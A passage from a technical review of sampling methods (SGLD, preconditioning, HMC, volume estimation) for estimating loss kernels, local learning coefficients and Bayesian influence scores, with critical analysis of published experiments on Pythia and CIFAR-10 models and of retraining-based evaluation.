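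The sampled networks don't need to be stored. A copy of Pythia-2.8B at two bytes per parameter takes 5.6 gigabytes, so 2,000 draws would fill 11 terabytes. Storing only the losses takes N(n + q) numbers for N draws and n + q examples. Another option is to update the covariances after each draw and discard the losses, which takes (n + q)² numbers however long the chains run. Storing the losses takes less space when there are fewer draws than examples. For 400 texts of 150 tokens and 2,000 draws, that means storing 120 million losses instead of covariances for 3.6 billion pairs of tokens.

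Having fewer draws than examples limits what the matrix can show. A covariance matrix estimated from N draws has at most N − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. The ImageNet kernel covers 10,000 images with 7,500 draws, so at least 2,501 of its eigenvalues are zero regardless of what the network has learned. Counting eigenvalues to find how many independent ways the losses vary, as Iba did for small statistical models, requires many more draws than the number of ways one expects to find.

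### Giving each parameter its own step size

Suppose U has curvature 20 in one direction and 20,000 in another. To keep the variance error in the steep direction to 5%, η must be about 10⁻⁵. At that step size, the sampler takes 10,000 steps to lose most of its dependence on the starting point in the flat direction, and most of those steps are needed only for that direction.

Preconditioned SGLD multiplies each parameter's drift and noise variance by a factor specific to that parameter. This scales both flows in the cloud argument equally, so they still cancel at exp(−U), and the sampler reaches the same distribution in fewer steps. The common version, RMSprop-SGLD, computes the factors from a running average of squared gradients, so parameters with large gradients move less. Because this average changes as the chain moves, exact sampling would need a correction term, which implementations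 often leave out. Kreer and colleagues found that preconditioned versions gave better results over a wider range of settings.

The same sampler works for objectives other than prediction error. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) applies it to a network with 15 convolutional layers that steers a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. The paper replaces the mean loss with the regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward that the network earns. During training, the network first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left corner, where the cheese often was, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average estimate of the local learning coefficient λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The regret fell as λ rose, as the paper's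 extension of singular learning theory predicts.

### Sampling only some of the weights

A sampler can also hold most weights at their trained values and move only the rest. Kreer and colleagues moved the attention weights in all their language-model experiments, and the weights of the multilayer perceptron layers in only some of them.

Unlike preconditioning, freezing some of the weights changes the distribution being sampled, and therefore what the kernel measures. In the earlier example with losses l₁ = l₂ = a²/2, the two examples have a correlation of 1 because both losses depend on a. If we freeze a, neither loss varies and the kernel shows no relation. Similarly, two texts that rely on the same perceptron weights may look unrelated when only the attention weights vary. Freezing weights also complicates comparisons with EK-FAC, since the two scores may disagree simply because they cover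 different weights.

Restricting which weights vary can also be useful. For example, freezing the last layer would remove the correlations that its weights create between images with the same label. Adam and colleagues found that these correlations can dominate the kernel at some settings. They instead let all the weights vary and deleted the links between images with the same label when drawing their map of the images.

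### Momentum

SGLD moves much like a random walk, which needs about 10,000 steps to get 100 step lengths from where it started, whereas steady movement in one direction needs 100. Samplers with momentum carry velocity over from one step to the next, so they cross wide, flat areas faster.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats U as the height of a landscape. It gives the parameters a random velocity, simulates them rolling without friction for a while, and then accepts or rejects the point they reach. An exact simulation would keep the total energy constant, so any change in energy measures the error from taking finite steps, and the acceptance rule corrects for it. This removes SGLD's step-size bias. But computing the change in energy requires the loss on the full training set, so the method suits small networks like those of Sommer and colleagues.

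With small batches, errors in the gradient keep adding energy to the simulated system. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo adds friction to remove this energy. It omits the exact acceptance rule, so some bias remains.

Microcanonical samplers, a more recent design, usually move the parameters at constant speed and use the gradient only to change their direction. The gradient turns the path towards more probable regions, at a rate chosen so that the time spent near each setting is proportional to exp(−U). Occasional random changes of direction keep the path from looping through the same settings. The long, smooth paths can reduce the number of gradients needed, but small-batch noise is a problem here too, because it disturbs the energy that the method is supposed to keep constant.

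The influence scores for Pythia-2.8B and the ImageNet loss kernel both come from SGLD or close variants of it. SGLD is practical at this scale because an update takes little more compute than an ordinary training step and works with any differentiable architecture. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the standard proofs of its convergence may not apply to singular models, and they suggest better samplers for future work.

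### Measuring the volume directly

If the aim is only to learn how large the region is, there is a faster approach that needs no chain. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained network, pick a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. The volume is then

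V = c_d × (average of r(u)^d),

where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Each distance takes only a handful of forward passes.

This estimate is correct on average but in practice almost always far too small. Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with half-axes of length 1 in 500 directions and 10 in the other 500. Its volume is 10^500 times that of the unit ball. A typical random direction lies about equally along the long and short axes, and the short ones determine where it leaves the ellipsoid, at a distance of about 1.41. That distance raised to the power 1,000 is about 10^148, so a typical sample gives an estimate that is too small by a factor of more than 10^350. The correct average depends on rare directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes, and no realistic sample contains one.

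Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by choosing long directions more often and correcting for this. They can compare versions of the method without knowing the true value, because an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has at most a one in a thousand chance of being a thousand times too large. A much larger estimate is therefore almost certainly more accurate. On a small network, weighting directions by the diagonal entries of the Hessian improved the estimate considerably. Using the full Hessian should have worked better but hardly helped, and they could not fully explain why. For larger networks, they used the running averages of squared gradients that the training algorithm had already computed.

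The largest network they measured was Pythia-31M. They estimate that a random draw from the distribution used to set its starting weights has a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a network that behaves almost identically, or about 12 zeros per parameter. They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which they had deliberately trained to generalise badly, and that one ended with the smaller volume. They do not know how accurate any of these figures is.

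The method also misses any part of the region that a straight line from w* cannot reach, including the curved low-loss paths between networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* adds that random directions can by chance line up with the flat axes of a small region, making it look larger than the regions it is compared with. The paper still favours the method because it is simple and takes little compute.

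When Scherlis and Belrose lowered the permitted change ε for the Pythia model, the estimated volume shrank like ε^(d/2). This is the rate for a regular model, but sampling-based estimates of λ are well below d/2. They suggest that the difference comes from measuring changes in predictions rather than loss, or from weighting the volume by the starting distribution. Using random directions may be enough to explain the difference. Almost every random direction has a component along which the predictions change quadratically. For small ε, that component alone determines the distance to the region's edge, which then shrinks like √ε even if many other directions are much flatter. A finite sample of directions would therefore show the regular rate whether or not the model is regular.

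SGLD does not give a volume directly, but runs at several temperatures can. Define a soft volume Z(β) as the integral of exp(−nβ[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)] − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). At β = 0 only the Gaussian is left, and Z(0) is (2π/γ)^(d/2). Differentiating the logarithm gives

ln Z(β) = ln Z(0) − ∫₀^β n·E_s[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)] ds,

where E_s is the average at inverse temperature s. Each run estimates the average excess loss at one temperature, and adding these up gives the volume. In the one-parameter example, Z falls from 0.79 to 0.56 as nβ goes from 0 to 10.

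Physicists call this thermodynamic integration. *Perspective* (2017), a review of energy landscapes in machine learning, describes its use to measure basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which descent leads to the same minimum. This takes a lot of computation, because checking whether a random walker is still in the basin requires a full minimization after each step. Checking whether a point is in a low-loss region is easier, since it takes only one evaluation of the loss. Scherlis and Belrose propose thermodynamic integration with SGLD as a slower but potentially more accurate way to check their own estimates.

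## Do the samplers stay in the region and give accurate estimates?

An SGLD run always produces a covariance matrix, even if the chain never sampled the localised posterior properly. To test a sampler, we need a quantity whose true value we know, and nobody knows the true loss kernel of a large network. The local learning coefficient λ is more useful here, because mathematicians have worked it out exactly for some models. Lau and colleagues estimate it as

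λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where E is the average over the localised posterior. This works because the volume of the low-loss region grows like ε^λ near w*. If we weight each parameter setting by the exponential of −nβ times its excess loss, the total weight is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ). The average excess loss is minus the derivative of the logarithm of this total with respect to nβ, which is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ leaves λ. The argument assumes a large nβ and ignores the Gaussian that holds the chain near w*.

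Ignoring the Gaussian can cause a large error in the estimate. In the one-parameter example with L_n = w²/2 and nβ = γ = 10, λ is ½. The exact distribution has variance 0.05, so the average loss is 0.025 and a perfect sampler returns 0.25, half the true value. SGLD with a step size of 0.01 returns 0.26, and the batch noise in that example raises this to 0.33. The errors from the step size and the batch noise both move the estimate towards the true value, so an estimate close to λ does not prove that the sampler works.

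### Models with known answers

The earliest large tests used deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and just multiply the input by several matrices. Many sets of matrices have the same product, so these models are singular. Miki Aoyagi derived formulas for their learning coefficients at any depth. Lau and colleagues used these formulas to check SGLD on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates followed the exact values. In 2025 Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland built a benchmark for samplers on the same kind of model. Among the samplers they compared, SGLD with RMSprop step sizes represented the local geometry most faithfully.

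Exact values of λ are also known for some nonlinear networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, λ is K(d + p − 1)/2, as long as K is not too large and the solution is typical. The formula subtracts 1 because each hidden unit's d + p weights can be rescaled in one way without changing the function. With four inputs, two outputs and three hidden units, λ is 7.5, compared with 9 for a regular model with the same 18 weights. A trained network may not be a typical solution. If it uses fewer distinct units than it has, K should be the number of distinct units.

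SGLD did badly in the most direct comparison so far. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that computes λ exactly for models with two parameters whose loss behaves like a polynomial. They applied it to small networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each number to the power r between layers. The test point sets both parameters to zero. For r = 2, they found:

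| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 (0.750) | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 (0.250) | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 (0.107) | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 (0.050) | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 (0.024) | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD also underestimated λ in every r = 3 and r = 4 network for which both methods produced an estimate. It failed numerically for some of the largest networks.

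Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout (γ = 1, a step size η of 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 updates), and they note that SGLD is sensitive to them. The chains were probably too short. In flat directions, a chain takes about 2/(ηγ) = 200,000 updates to lose most of its dependence on its starting point. After 10,000 updates, each parameter has typically moved by about 0.32, a third of the Gaussian's standard deviation.

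More layers make this worse. The exact values for r = 2 match those for the one-layer loss raised to the powers 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. At five layers, a one-layer loss of 0.1 becomes 10⁻³¹, so the loss is almost zero along a chain that stays near the origin.

Some underestimation would remain even with perfect sampling. For the loss u²v², the exact λ is ½, but the effect of the logarithmic factor in the volume formula shrinks very slowly as nβ grows. With nβ = 10,000 and a Gaussian of standard deviation 2, the exact average excess loss gives an estimate of 0.43.

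SGLD's estimates were better at ranking the networks than at matching their exact values. Nine of the networks with more than one layer have both an exact value and an estimate, and SGLD put 33 of their 36 pairs in the right order. The three mistakes were all between networks with neighbouring exact values.

The polynomial results show how SGLD can fail, but not how large the error is in a language model. The test point is an extreme case, with every weight at zero and a loss that hardly rises in any direction. Most of a real network's λ could come from directions with ordinary curvature, which a chain explores much faster. However, the steepest of those directions also limit the step size, so in a large network the chain can still be slow to explore flat directions. Deep linear networks are closer in size to language models but lack nonlinear units.

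A correct λ̂ would not guarantee a correct loss kernel either, because λ̂ is a single total over all directions. If the samples' spread is 5% too large in one direction and 5% too small in another, the two errors can cancel in λ̂ but still distort the covariances between examples' losses.

### When the loss slopes or the measurement is noisy

The estimator subtracts L_n(w*) on the assumption that w* is a minimum. If the loss instead has a constant slope g at w* and no curvature, the chain moves downhill until the Gaussian term balances the slope, and the estimate becomes −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. A learning coefficient can't be negative, so this value can't be used to estimate λ.

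In 2019 Imai proposed an estimator that needs no reference loss:

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)].

In a quadratic direction where the Gaussian is negligible, the loss has variance 1/(2(nβ)²), so this estimate is also ½. But it has a different weakness, which is that noise from measuring the loss on random batches of data inflates it. If nβ is 1,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise alone adds 100 to the estimate.

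Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, removes this noise by measuring the loss on several independent batches at the same parameter setting. Differences between these measurements can't come from the parameters moving, so their variance estimates the noise, and Cai subtracts it. He proves that the result is correct on average for the path the chain took.

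In five training runs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the correction accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. In all five runs, the corrected values fell until the middle of training and then rose. Noise had hidden this rise in the uncorrected values, which kept falling between epochs 40 and 100.

Cai's correction applies only to the measurement of the loss. It doesn't remove the effect of batch noise on the chain's movements, the error from finite steps, or the contribution of a slope, which is now +(nβ)²|g|²/γ. The loss kernel doesn't need the correction if the loss on each compared example is computed directly at every draw, because that measurement uses no random batch. Problems with the chain itself still affect the kernel.

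### How far chains move the weights of a language model

Ji and colleagues measured those movements in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on predicting closing brackets. They sampled four attention heads, one multilayer perceptron layer and the whole model, each at four points in training, with two chains per case. For reference, they defined a prediction-preserving region. A network in this region must make predictions that diverge from the original's by at most 0.02 nats, and its loss must change by at most 0.1 and its accuracy by at most two percentage points. No group of weights may move by more than half its typical (root-mean-square) size.

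One set of runs used the standard settings of a public software library, with γ = 100, nβ = 636 and 160 updates. The weights moved about three times their typical size with a step size of 10⁻⁵, and about seven times with 10⁻⁴. None of the 48 chains ended inside the region at either step size. The median divergence of the predictions was 1.56 nats for the smaller step and 3.20 nats for the larger.

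Most of the movement came from the added noise, whose size doesn't depend on the loss. But the loss gradient's small contribution also trained the model on the bracket examples. With the smaller step, the whole model's average loss at the final checkpoint fell from 1.38 to 0.81. Across the 24 cases, at least 21 estimates of λ were negative, and the median at these settings was −172. Pythia-1B was trained on general text, so its parameters need not be at a minimum of the loss on the bracket examples, and the slope problem appears.

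This also shows that low loss doesn't guarantee preserved predictions. A chain that reaches lower loss than w* is still in the low-loss region, because the region is defined by excess loss, but it no longer samples variants of the same network. The problem should be milder when the sampler uses the model's training data, though the noise moves the weights just as far.

In a separate sweep over training, Ji and colleagues used much weaker localisation and a lower nβ. The whole model's average loss rose to 10.56, close to the 10.83 it would get by assigning equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary.

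Running the standard chains for longer would not return them to the region. With γ = 100, the Gaussian gives a standard deviation of 0.1 in a flat direction. The measured movements imply that a typical weight is about 0.013, so a chain at equilibrium would move such weights by about 7.7 times their size.

Increasing γ to a million kept all 48 chains inside the region, and the weights moved by only 8% of their typical size. With γ this large, the loss gradient hardly affected the chains, so the draws came almost entirely from the Gaussian. A loss kernel computed from these draws would reduce to dot products of gradients.

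In principle, we can raise nβ along with γ, so that the loss still shapes the distribution inside a small region. Ji and colleagues tried this with a sampler that uses the full dataset and accepts or rejects each step, which removes SGLD's bias from finite steps and batch noise. For each of 630 combinations of component, checkpoint, localisation and temperature, they ran four chains on the real loss and four on its quadratic approximation. Both sets of chains passed the convergence checks on the loss in only 405 combinations. Many failures occurred at the highest values of nβ, where the steepest directions force the sampler to take small steps, so it explores the flat directions very slowly. Other chains failed in perceptron layers because weak localisation let them leave the region.

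### Estimating λ without a chain

If the loss is quadratic, the estimator's average can be calculated exactly. In a direction with curvature μ, the localised posterior has variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average excess loss is μ/2 times this. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ).

A direction contributes almost ½ if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), exactly ¼ if it equals γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if it is far below. With the ImageNet kernel's nβ of 20 and γ of 4,000, a curvature of 200 contributes ¼ and a curvature of 2 contributes 0.005. The formula is therefore a soft count of the directions that the loss constrains more strongly than the Gaussian does. When the Gaussian dominates in every direction, the formula is no longer a count and reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures.

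Instead of using SGLD, Ji and colleagues draw displacements from a Gaussian scaled to the typical size of each group of weights. To stay inside the prediction-preserving region, they keep only the draws that fall within it. They weight each of these by exp(−nβK), where K is the average divergence of the new predictions from the original ones. Using K instead of the loss also removes the slope problem.

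For displacements of 2.5% of typical weight size, all 256 draws stayed inside the region in 99.96% of the combinations of component and checkpoint. That share fell to 52% at displacements of 20% and to 18% at 40%. Weighting the draws works only while their weights are fairly similar. If nβ is high, a few draws receive nearly all the weight and the average becomes unreliable.

For higher nβ, they calculated the curvatures of each component numerically and put them into the formula. They also drew samples from the corresponding Gaussian distribution to check how much the formula leaves out. At the highest setting they checked, the non-quadratic part of the loss changed the estimate by a median of 0.032%, so curvature gives nearly the same answer as sampling inside this region. This weakens the case for using sampling to detect structure that the Hessian misses, at least for single components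 of one model on one task.

The curvature calculation also casts doubt on treating any of these numbers as λ. The estimate should level off at λ as nβ increases, but it didn't in the final Pythia-1B checkpoint. Each tenfold increase in nβ/γ from 10⁴ to 10⁶ multiplied the estimate by about four, and further increases brought in more directions with tiny curvature. So the estimate depends on the threshold we set for calling a direction constrained.

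### Chain length

The fading time also shows which published chains were long enough to settle. In a completely flat direction, a chain's variance reaches about 1 − exp(−ηγT) of its final value after T plain SGLD updates. The table applies this formula to the published settings, counting discarded updates in T. The values in the last three columns are calculated rather than measured.

| Run | Updates per chain | Final standard deviation, 1/√γ | Updates to fade, 2/(ηγ) | Share of final variance reached |
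|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss kernel, ImageNet | 600 | 0.016 | 10 | 100% |
| Influence, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.010 | 20 | 100% |
| Influence, Pythia-2.8B | 1,100 | 0.012 | 357 | 99.8% |
| Influence, Pythia timing runs | 500 | 0.058 | 1,333 | 53% |
| Ji and colleagues, small step | 160 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 15% |
| Ji and colleagues, large step | 160 | 0.1 | 200 | 80% |
| Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues | 10,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 10% |

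Preconditioning would change the last two columns. A full share also doesn't mean that the chain stayed in the region. If typical weights in Pythia-2.8B are about as large as in Pythia-1B, a chain with a standard deviation of 0.012 moves a typical weight by nearly its own size.

Stopping a chain early has an effect similar to using a larger γ. Near the start, the variance is about ηT in every direction, however steep the loss is, just as it would be under a narrow Gaussian. At the end of the Pythia timing runs, the spread in flat directions matches that of a fully settled chain with γ = 570 rather than the stated 300.

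### Which errors change a ranking

Many uses of the loss kernel and influence scores need only the ranking of examples. Whether sampling errors change that ranking depends on the kind of error.

If a sampler leaves the region, its estimate can change completely. As a network approaches random guessing, its losses rise together on examples that have nothing in common, and these shared changes can obscure the relations we want to measure. The weakly localised sweep by Ji and colleagues gives some evidence for this. They compared each component's SGLD estimate over training with the total curvature measured inside the region. After controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation was −0.07, so the chain was measuring something different from the local curvature rather than giving a noisier version of it.

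A chain that has not settled has been a less serious problem in the cases studied so far. In the same sweep, the loss was still rising during the recorded draws in 90.5% of the single-component runs. Averaging only the last 60 draws instead of all of them nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the order of the components, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two rankings. The 33 correctly ordered pairs of polynomial networks fit the same pattern.

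Those results concern components and whole networks, and rankings of examples may be less stable. In the earlier three-parameter model, the example with loss (a + b)²/2 had a correlation of 0.4 with example 1 and 0.6 with example 3. At the very start of a chain, a and b have equal variances, so both correlations are 0.5. Examples 1 and 3 are then tied, and their order in the estimated ranking depends on sampling noise.

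Running longer chains cannot remove an estimate's dependence on nβ and γ, because these settings are part of what the method measures. Absolute values from runs with different settings are therefore not comparable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* acknowledges that there is no rigorous understanding of how to choose the settings. Small changes to them may have little effect on rankings. When Ji and colleagues doubled or halved the temperature or the width of the Gaussian, the new rankings of 18 components had correlations of at least 0.975 with the original.

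Larger changes in nβ/γ can reverse the order of two components' estimates. Suppose one component has a single direction with curvature 1,000 and another has ten directions, each with curvature 10. If nβ/γ is 0.001, the quadratic formula gives 0.25 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If nβ/γ is 1, it gives 0.5 and 4.5.

The units of the weights also matter. Ji and colleagues measured how the total curvature of each component changed during training, once in units of the final weights and once in units of the weights at each checkpoint. The two curves had a median rank correlation of only 0.60. Changing γ also changes which images are similar under the loss kernel. A longer chain can make the ranking more precise, but it cannot determine which γ to use.

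## Do the influence scores predict the effect of changing the training data?

Even a perfectly sampled influence score could mispredict the effect of changing the training data, because the retrained network can end up far from w*. The direct test is to change the data, retrain, and compare the result with the prediction. Leave-one-out retraining is usually too noisy for this, so most researchers change many examples at once.

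### The linear datamodelling score

Park and colleagues introduced the standard test together with TRAK. The test assumes that the effects of training examples add up, so the prediction for a training subset is the sum of its members' influence scores.

Suppose there are four training examples, and a method estimates their influence on the loss of one test image as −0.4 for A, −0.1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. We train a new network on each pair of examples and measure its loss on the test image. With invented losses, the results might be:

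| Training subset | Sum of scores | Loss after retraining | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| A, D | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C | −0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| B, D | −0.1 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 |
| B, C | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5 | 4 |
| C, D | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |

The method puts two neighbouring pairs of subsets in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.89. The linear datamodelling score averages this correlation over many test examples. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guesses give about 0. In a typical test, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 copies of the language model GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a random half of the training text.

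The test compares only ranks, so a method can do well without getting the size of any effect right. Multiplying all the influence scores by ten, for example, wouldn't change the result. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the test also covers only additive predictions, which sum the scores of individual training examples. If two examples are near copies, removing either one may hardly matter while removing both matters a lot, and no pair of individual scores can represent both effects.

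Randomness in retraining lowers the result too. Two networks trained on the same subset with different seeds have different losses, and no attribution method can predict that difference. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that for ordinary correlations

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + r/k),

where k is the number of retrainings per subset and r is the variance that comes from the seed divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. They estimate a median r of 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A method with a true correlation of 0.30 would thus score about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 with one retraining per subset, and 0.23 with five. On WikiText-2 it would score 0.25 with one. Rank correlations behave almost the same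 way in their experiments. They can correct for the noise with as few as two retrainings per subset.

### Retraining an image classifier

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* contains two tests of this kind. For the first, Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters on CIFAR-10 for eight epochs and computed all influence scores from that one network. They picked a set of images whose influence they wanted to test, called the attribution set, and trained 100 new networks for one epoch each on random subsets containing between 10% and 70% of it. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as queries and ran the whole procedure five times with different seeds.

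The Bayesian scores and EK-FAC predicted the retrained losses about equally well. EK-FAC was slightly ahead with large attribution sets, though within the margin of error, and the Bayesian scores were slightly ahead with small ones. Both did consistently better than gradient similarity and TRAK, but TRAK was at a disadvantage because it usually averages over several trained models and was given only one here. EK-FAC ran about five times faster than the sampler. Kreer and colleagues publish the CIFAR-10 scores only as plots, so these differences are hard to quantify exactly.

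The sampler settings mattered little in this test. With an attribution set of 10% of the images, the scores stayed similar for nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000, as long as the first 100 draws were discarded and the chain's loss converged.

Kreer and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian scores may do better with little data because the sampler is sensitive to features of the loss beyond its curvature, but they can't rule out errors in EK-FAC's approximation or some more mundane difference. The retraining is also unusual with so little data. The smallest subsets in their sweep contain 475 images, which is 10% of an attribution set that is itself 10% of 47,500 images. With their batch size of 1,024, one epoch on 475 images is a single update after a short warm-up phase, and predicting the effect of one update is a different task from predicting the effect of full training.

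The definition of the score in Kreer and colleagues' appendix is also a problem. The usual version ranks the training subsets separately for each test image, but their formula ranks the test images by loss separately for each retrained network. Suppose a hard image has a loss of about 2 whatever the training subset, and an easy one has a loss of about 0.5. A method that always gives the hard image the higher total would rank the two correctly without predicting the effect of any change in the data. The formula might just be a mistake in the write-up, but if their code follows it, the test partly measures whether influence scores track difficulty, and its results are not comparable with those of other papers.

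### Fine-tuning a language model

The second test used Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies for one epoch, each on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences of 1,024 tokens, and measured the losses on 256 other sequences. The results were:

| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
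| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian method scored half as high as EK-FAC and well below gradient similarity, the simplest of the three methods. Its score of 0.110 was the best from a wide search over sampler settings. Someone who had to choose the settings without retraining 100 models would probably get a lower score.

Kreer and colleagues do not say what the standard deviations measure. If they measure the spread over the 100 subsets, the averages are much more precise than the table suggests, and the gap of 0.11 is unlikely to be due to chance. If they measure the spread over repeated experiments, the gap is no larger than one standard deviation.

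Their explanation is that sampling is harder in language models, and that nobody yet understands how β, γ and the step size interact there. They expect better samplers to close the gap. The gradient similarity result gives this some support. With a very strong Gaussian, a perfectly sampled Bayesian score reduces to gradient similarity, so it should do about as well on the same weights. The Bayesian score fell well short of that, which suggests a problem with the estimate and not only with the idea. One possible cause is noise. The run kept 1,200 draws, so each correlation between two texts has a standard error of at least 0.03, and each prediction adds up the scores of about 2,000 texts.

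Another possible cause is that the sampler moved only the attention weights, whereas fine-tuning changed all the weights. Sampling all the weights could test this and would take little compute for a model of this size.

In the abstract, Kreer and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art results on predicting retraining experiments". The CIFAR-10 test supports only the weaker claim that the method roughly matches EK-FAC on one small image classifier, and the language-model test contradicts the claim that it is state of the art in general. EK-FAC is also not the strongest possible baseline. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC and refines its inverse Hessian with hundreds of further steps per query. The paper describes ASTRA as more precise but does not include it in either test. The tests also leave out methods that follow the whole course of training, and averages over several trained networks, which usually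 improve attribution.

### Variation between seeds

The scores changed substantially across the five CIFAR-10 repeats, even though all the settings stayed the same. Within each repeat, the Bayesian scores, EK-FAC and gradient similarity agreed with each other. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the linear datamodelling score is an unreliable measure of attribution methods, or influence functions in general fail to predict what would happen if the training data changed.

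Judging by the work of Vary and colleagues, the measure seems at least partly responsible. An r of 3.43 means that the seed accounts for about 77% of the variance in a typical test image's output across retrained networks, and the choice of training data for only 23%. Kreer and colleagues appear to have retrained once per subset. Using 10,000 test images doesn't average out the noise from the seed, because the losses on all the images are computed with the same retrained network for each subset, so an unlucky run affects many of them at once. However, the r of 3.43 comes from a different training recipe, and the correction applies to the usual form of the score.

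The influence scores may still be poor predictors of retraining. Bae and colleagues found that classical influence functions predict the response of a network held near its old parameters far better than they predict retraining. We can't tell from the five repeats whether noise or the scores are the problem, because each repeat changed both the network that supplied the scores and the networks used to check them. Keeping the first network fixed and retraining many times on each subset would help. If the correlation then settled at a high value, the problem was noise rather than the scores, and the reverse if it settled at a low value. Repeating this with a different first network would show how much the scores depend on which network they come from.

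### Tests by other groups

As of late 2026, no independent group seems to have reported a retraining score for the Bayesian influence function. Vary and colleagues tested TRAK, EK-FAC and two methods that use several points in training, TracIn and SOURCE. They released their retrained-model outputs, so someone could add the Bayesian scores to the comparison without retraining anything, as long as they computed them for the same models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the local Bayesian method as a second estimator alongside a classical one, but doesn't test the method's accuracy.

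Results also depend on the benchmark. Some benchmarks test whether a method ranks known supporting texts first, such as documents that state a fact the model has learned. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that these tests lead to conflicting conclusions. BM25, a decades-old keyword search that doesn't use the model, beats gradient-based attribution on some of them and loses on others. A text that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from, so a method could do well on tests for one and badly on tests for the other.

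### What the speed comparison measures

The Bayesian method was much faster than EK-FAC on models much larger than a ResNet-9. Kreer and colleagues timed both methods on Pythia models of increasing size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured how long each method took to compute the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries, each a prompt with a completion. For the largest models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of graphics memory.

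This result compares how much compute the methods need. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows which method's scores were more accurate. In the one check on quality, which used a query where an AI assistant describes its objective function, Kreer and colleagues judge that both methods performed poorly on Pythia-2.8B. The texts that each method ranked highest had no obvious relation to the query, apart from shared words such as "my" and "to" in the Bayesian case. The researchers suggest the small model and the small pool of 400 texts as possible reasons.

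The task also suits sampling because it involves only 400 training texts and 18 queries. EK-FAC needs a fitting stage, here on a million texts, however few scores are computed afterwards. The fit (41 gibibytes on disk for Pythia-2.8B) can then be reused for any number of queries. The sampler needs 2,000 forward passes for each additional training text, so its advantage would shrink and probably reverse in a search through millions of documents. Its advantage is more robust for scores between individual tokens, which EK-FAC cannot easily provide.

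Two choices in the set-up also affect the size of the gap. EK-FAC ran out of memory at its normal settings, so Kreer and colleagues used an option that lowers numerical precision and moves part of the work to the CPU. The sampler's chains were also too short to settle in flat directions. Longer chains would take more computation, and it is unknown whether they would improve the scores.

### Loss covariances without SGLD

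A group at the University of Illinois arrived at a similar score by a different route. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Daunce*, also compute the covariance between the losses on a training example and a test example. But they get their collection of networks by fine-tuning several copies of the trained one, each with slightly different random pushes from the training examples. Leaving out constants, each copy minimises

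(1/n) Σᵢ [l_i(w) − 2ξᵢ ∇l_i(w*)ᵀ(w − w*)],

where every ξᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. If all the ξᵢ were exactly ½, the added terms would cancel the slope of the loss at w* and the copy would stay where it is. Because they vary, the copy moves by approximately

H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σᵢ (2ξᵢ − 1) ∇l_i(w*).

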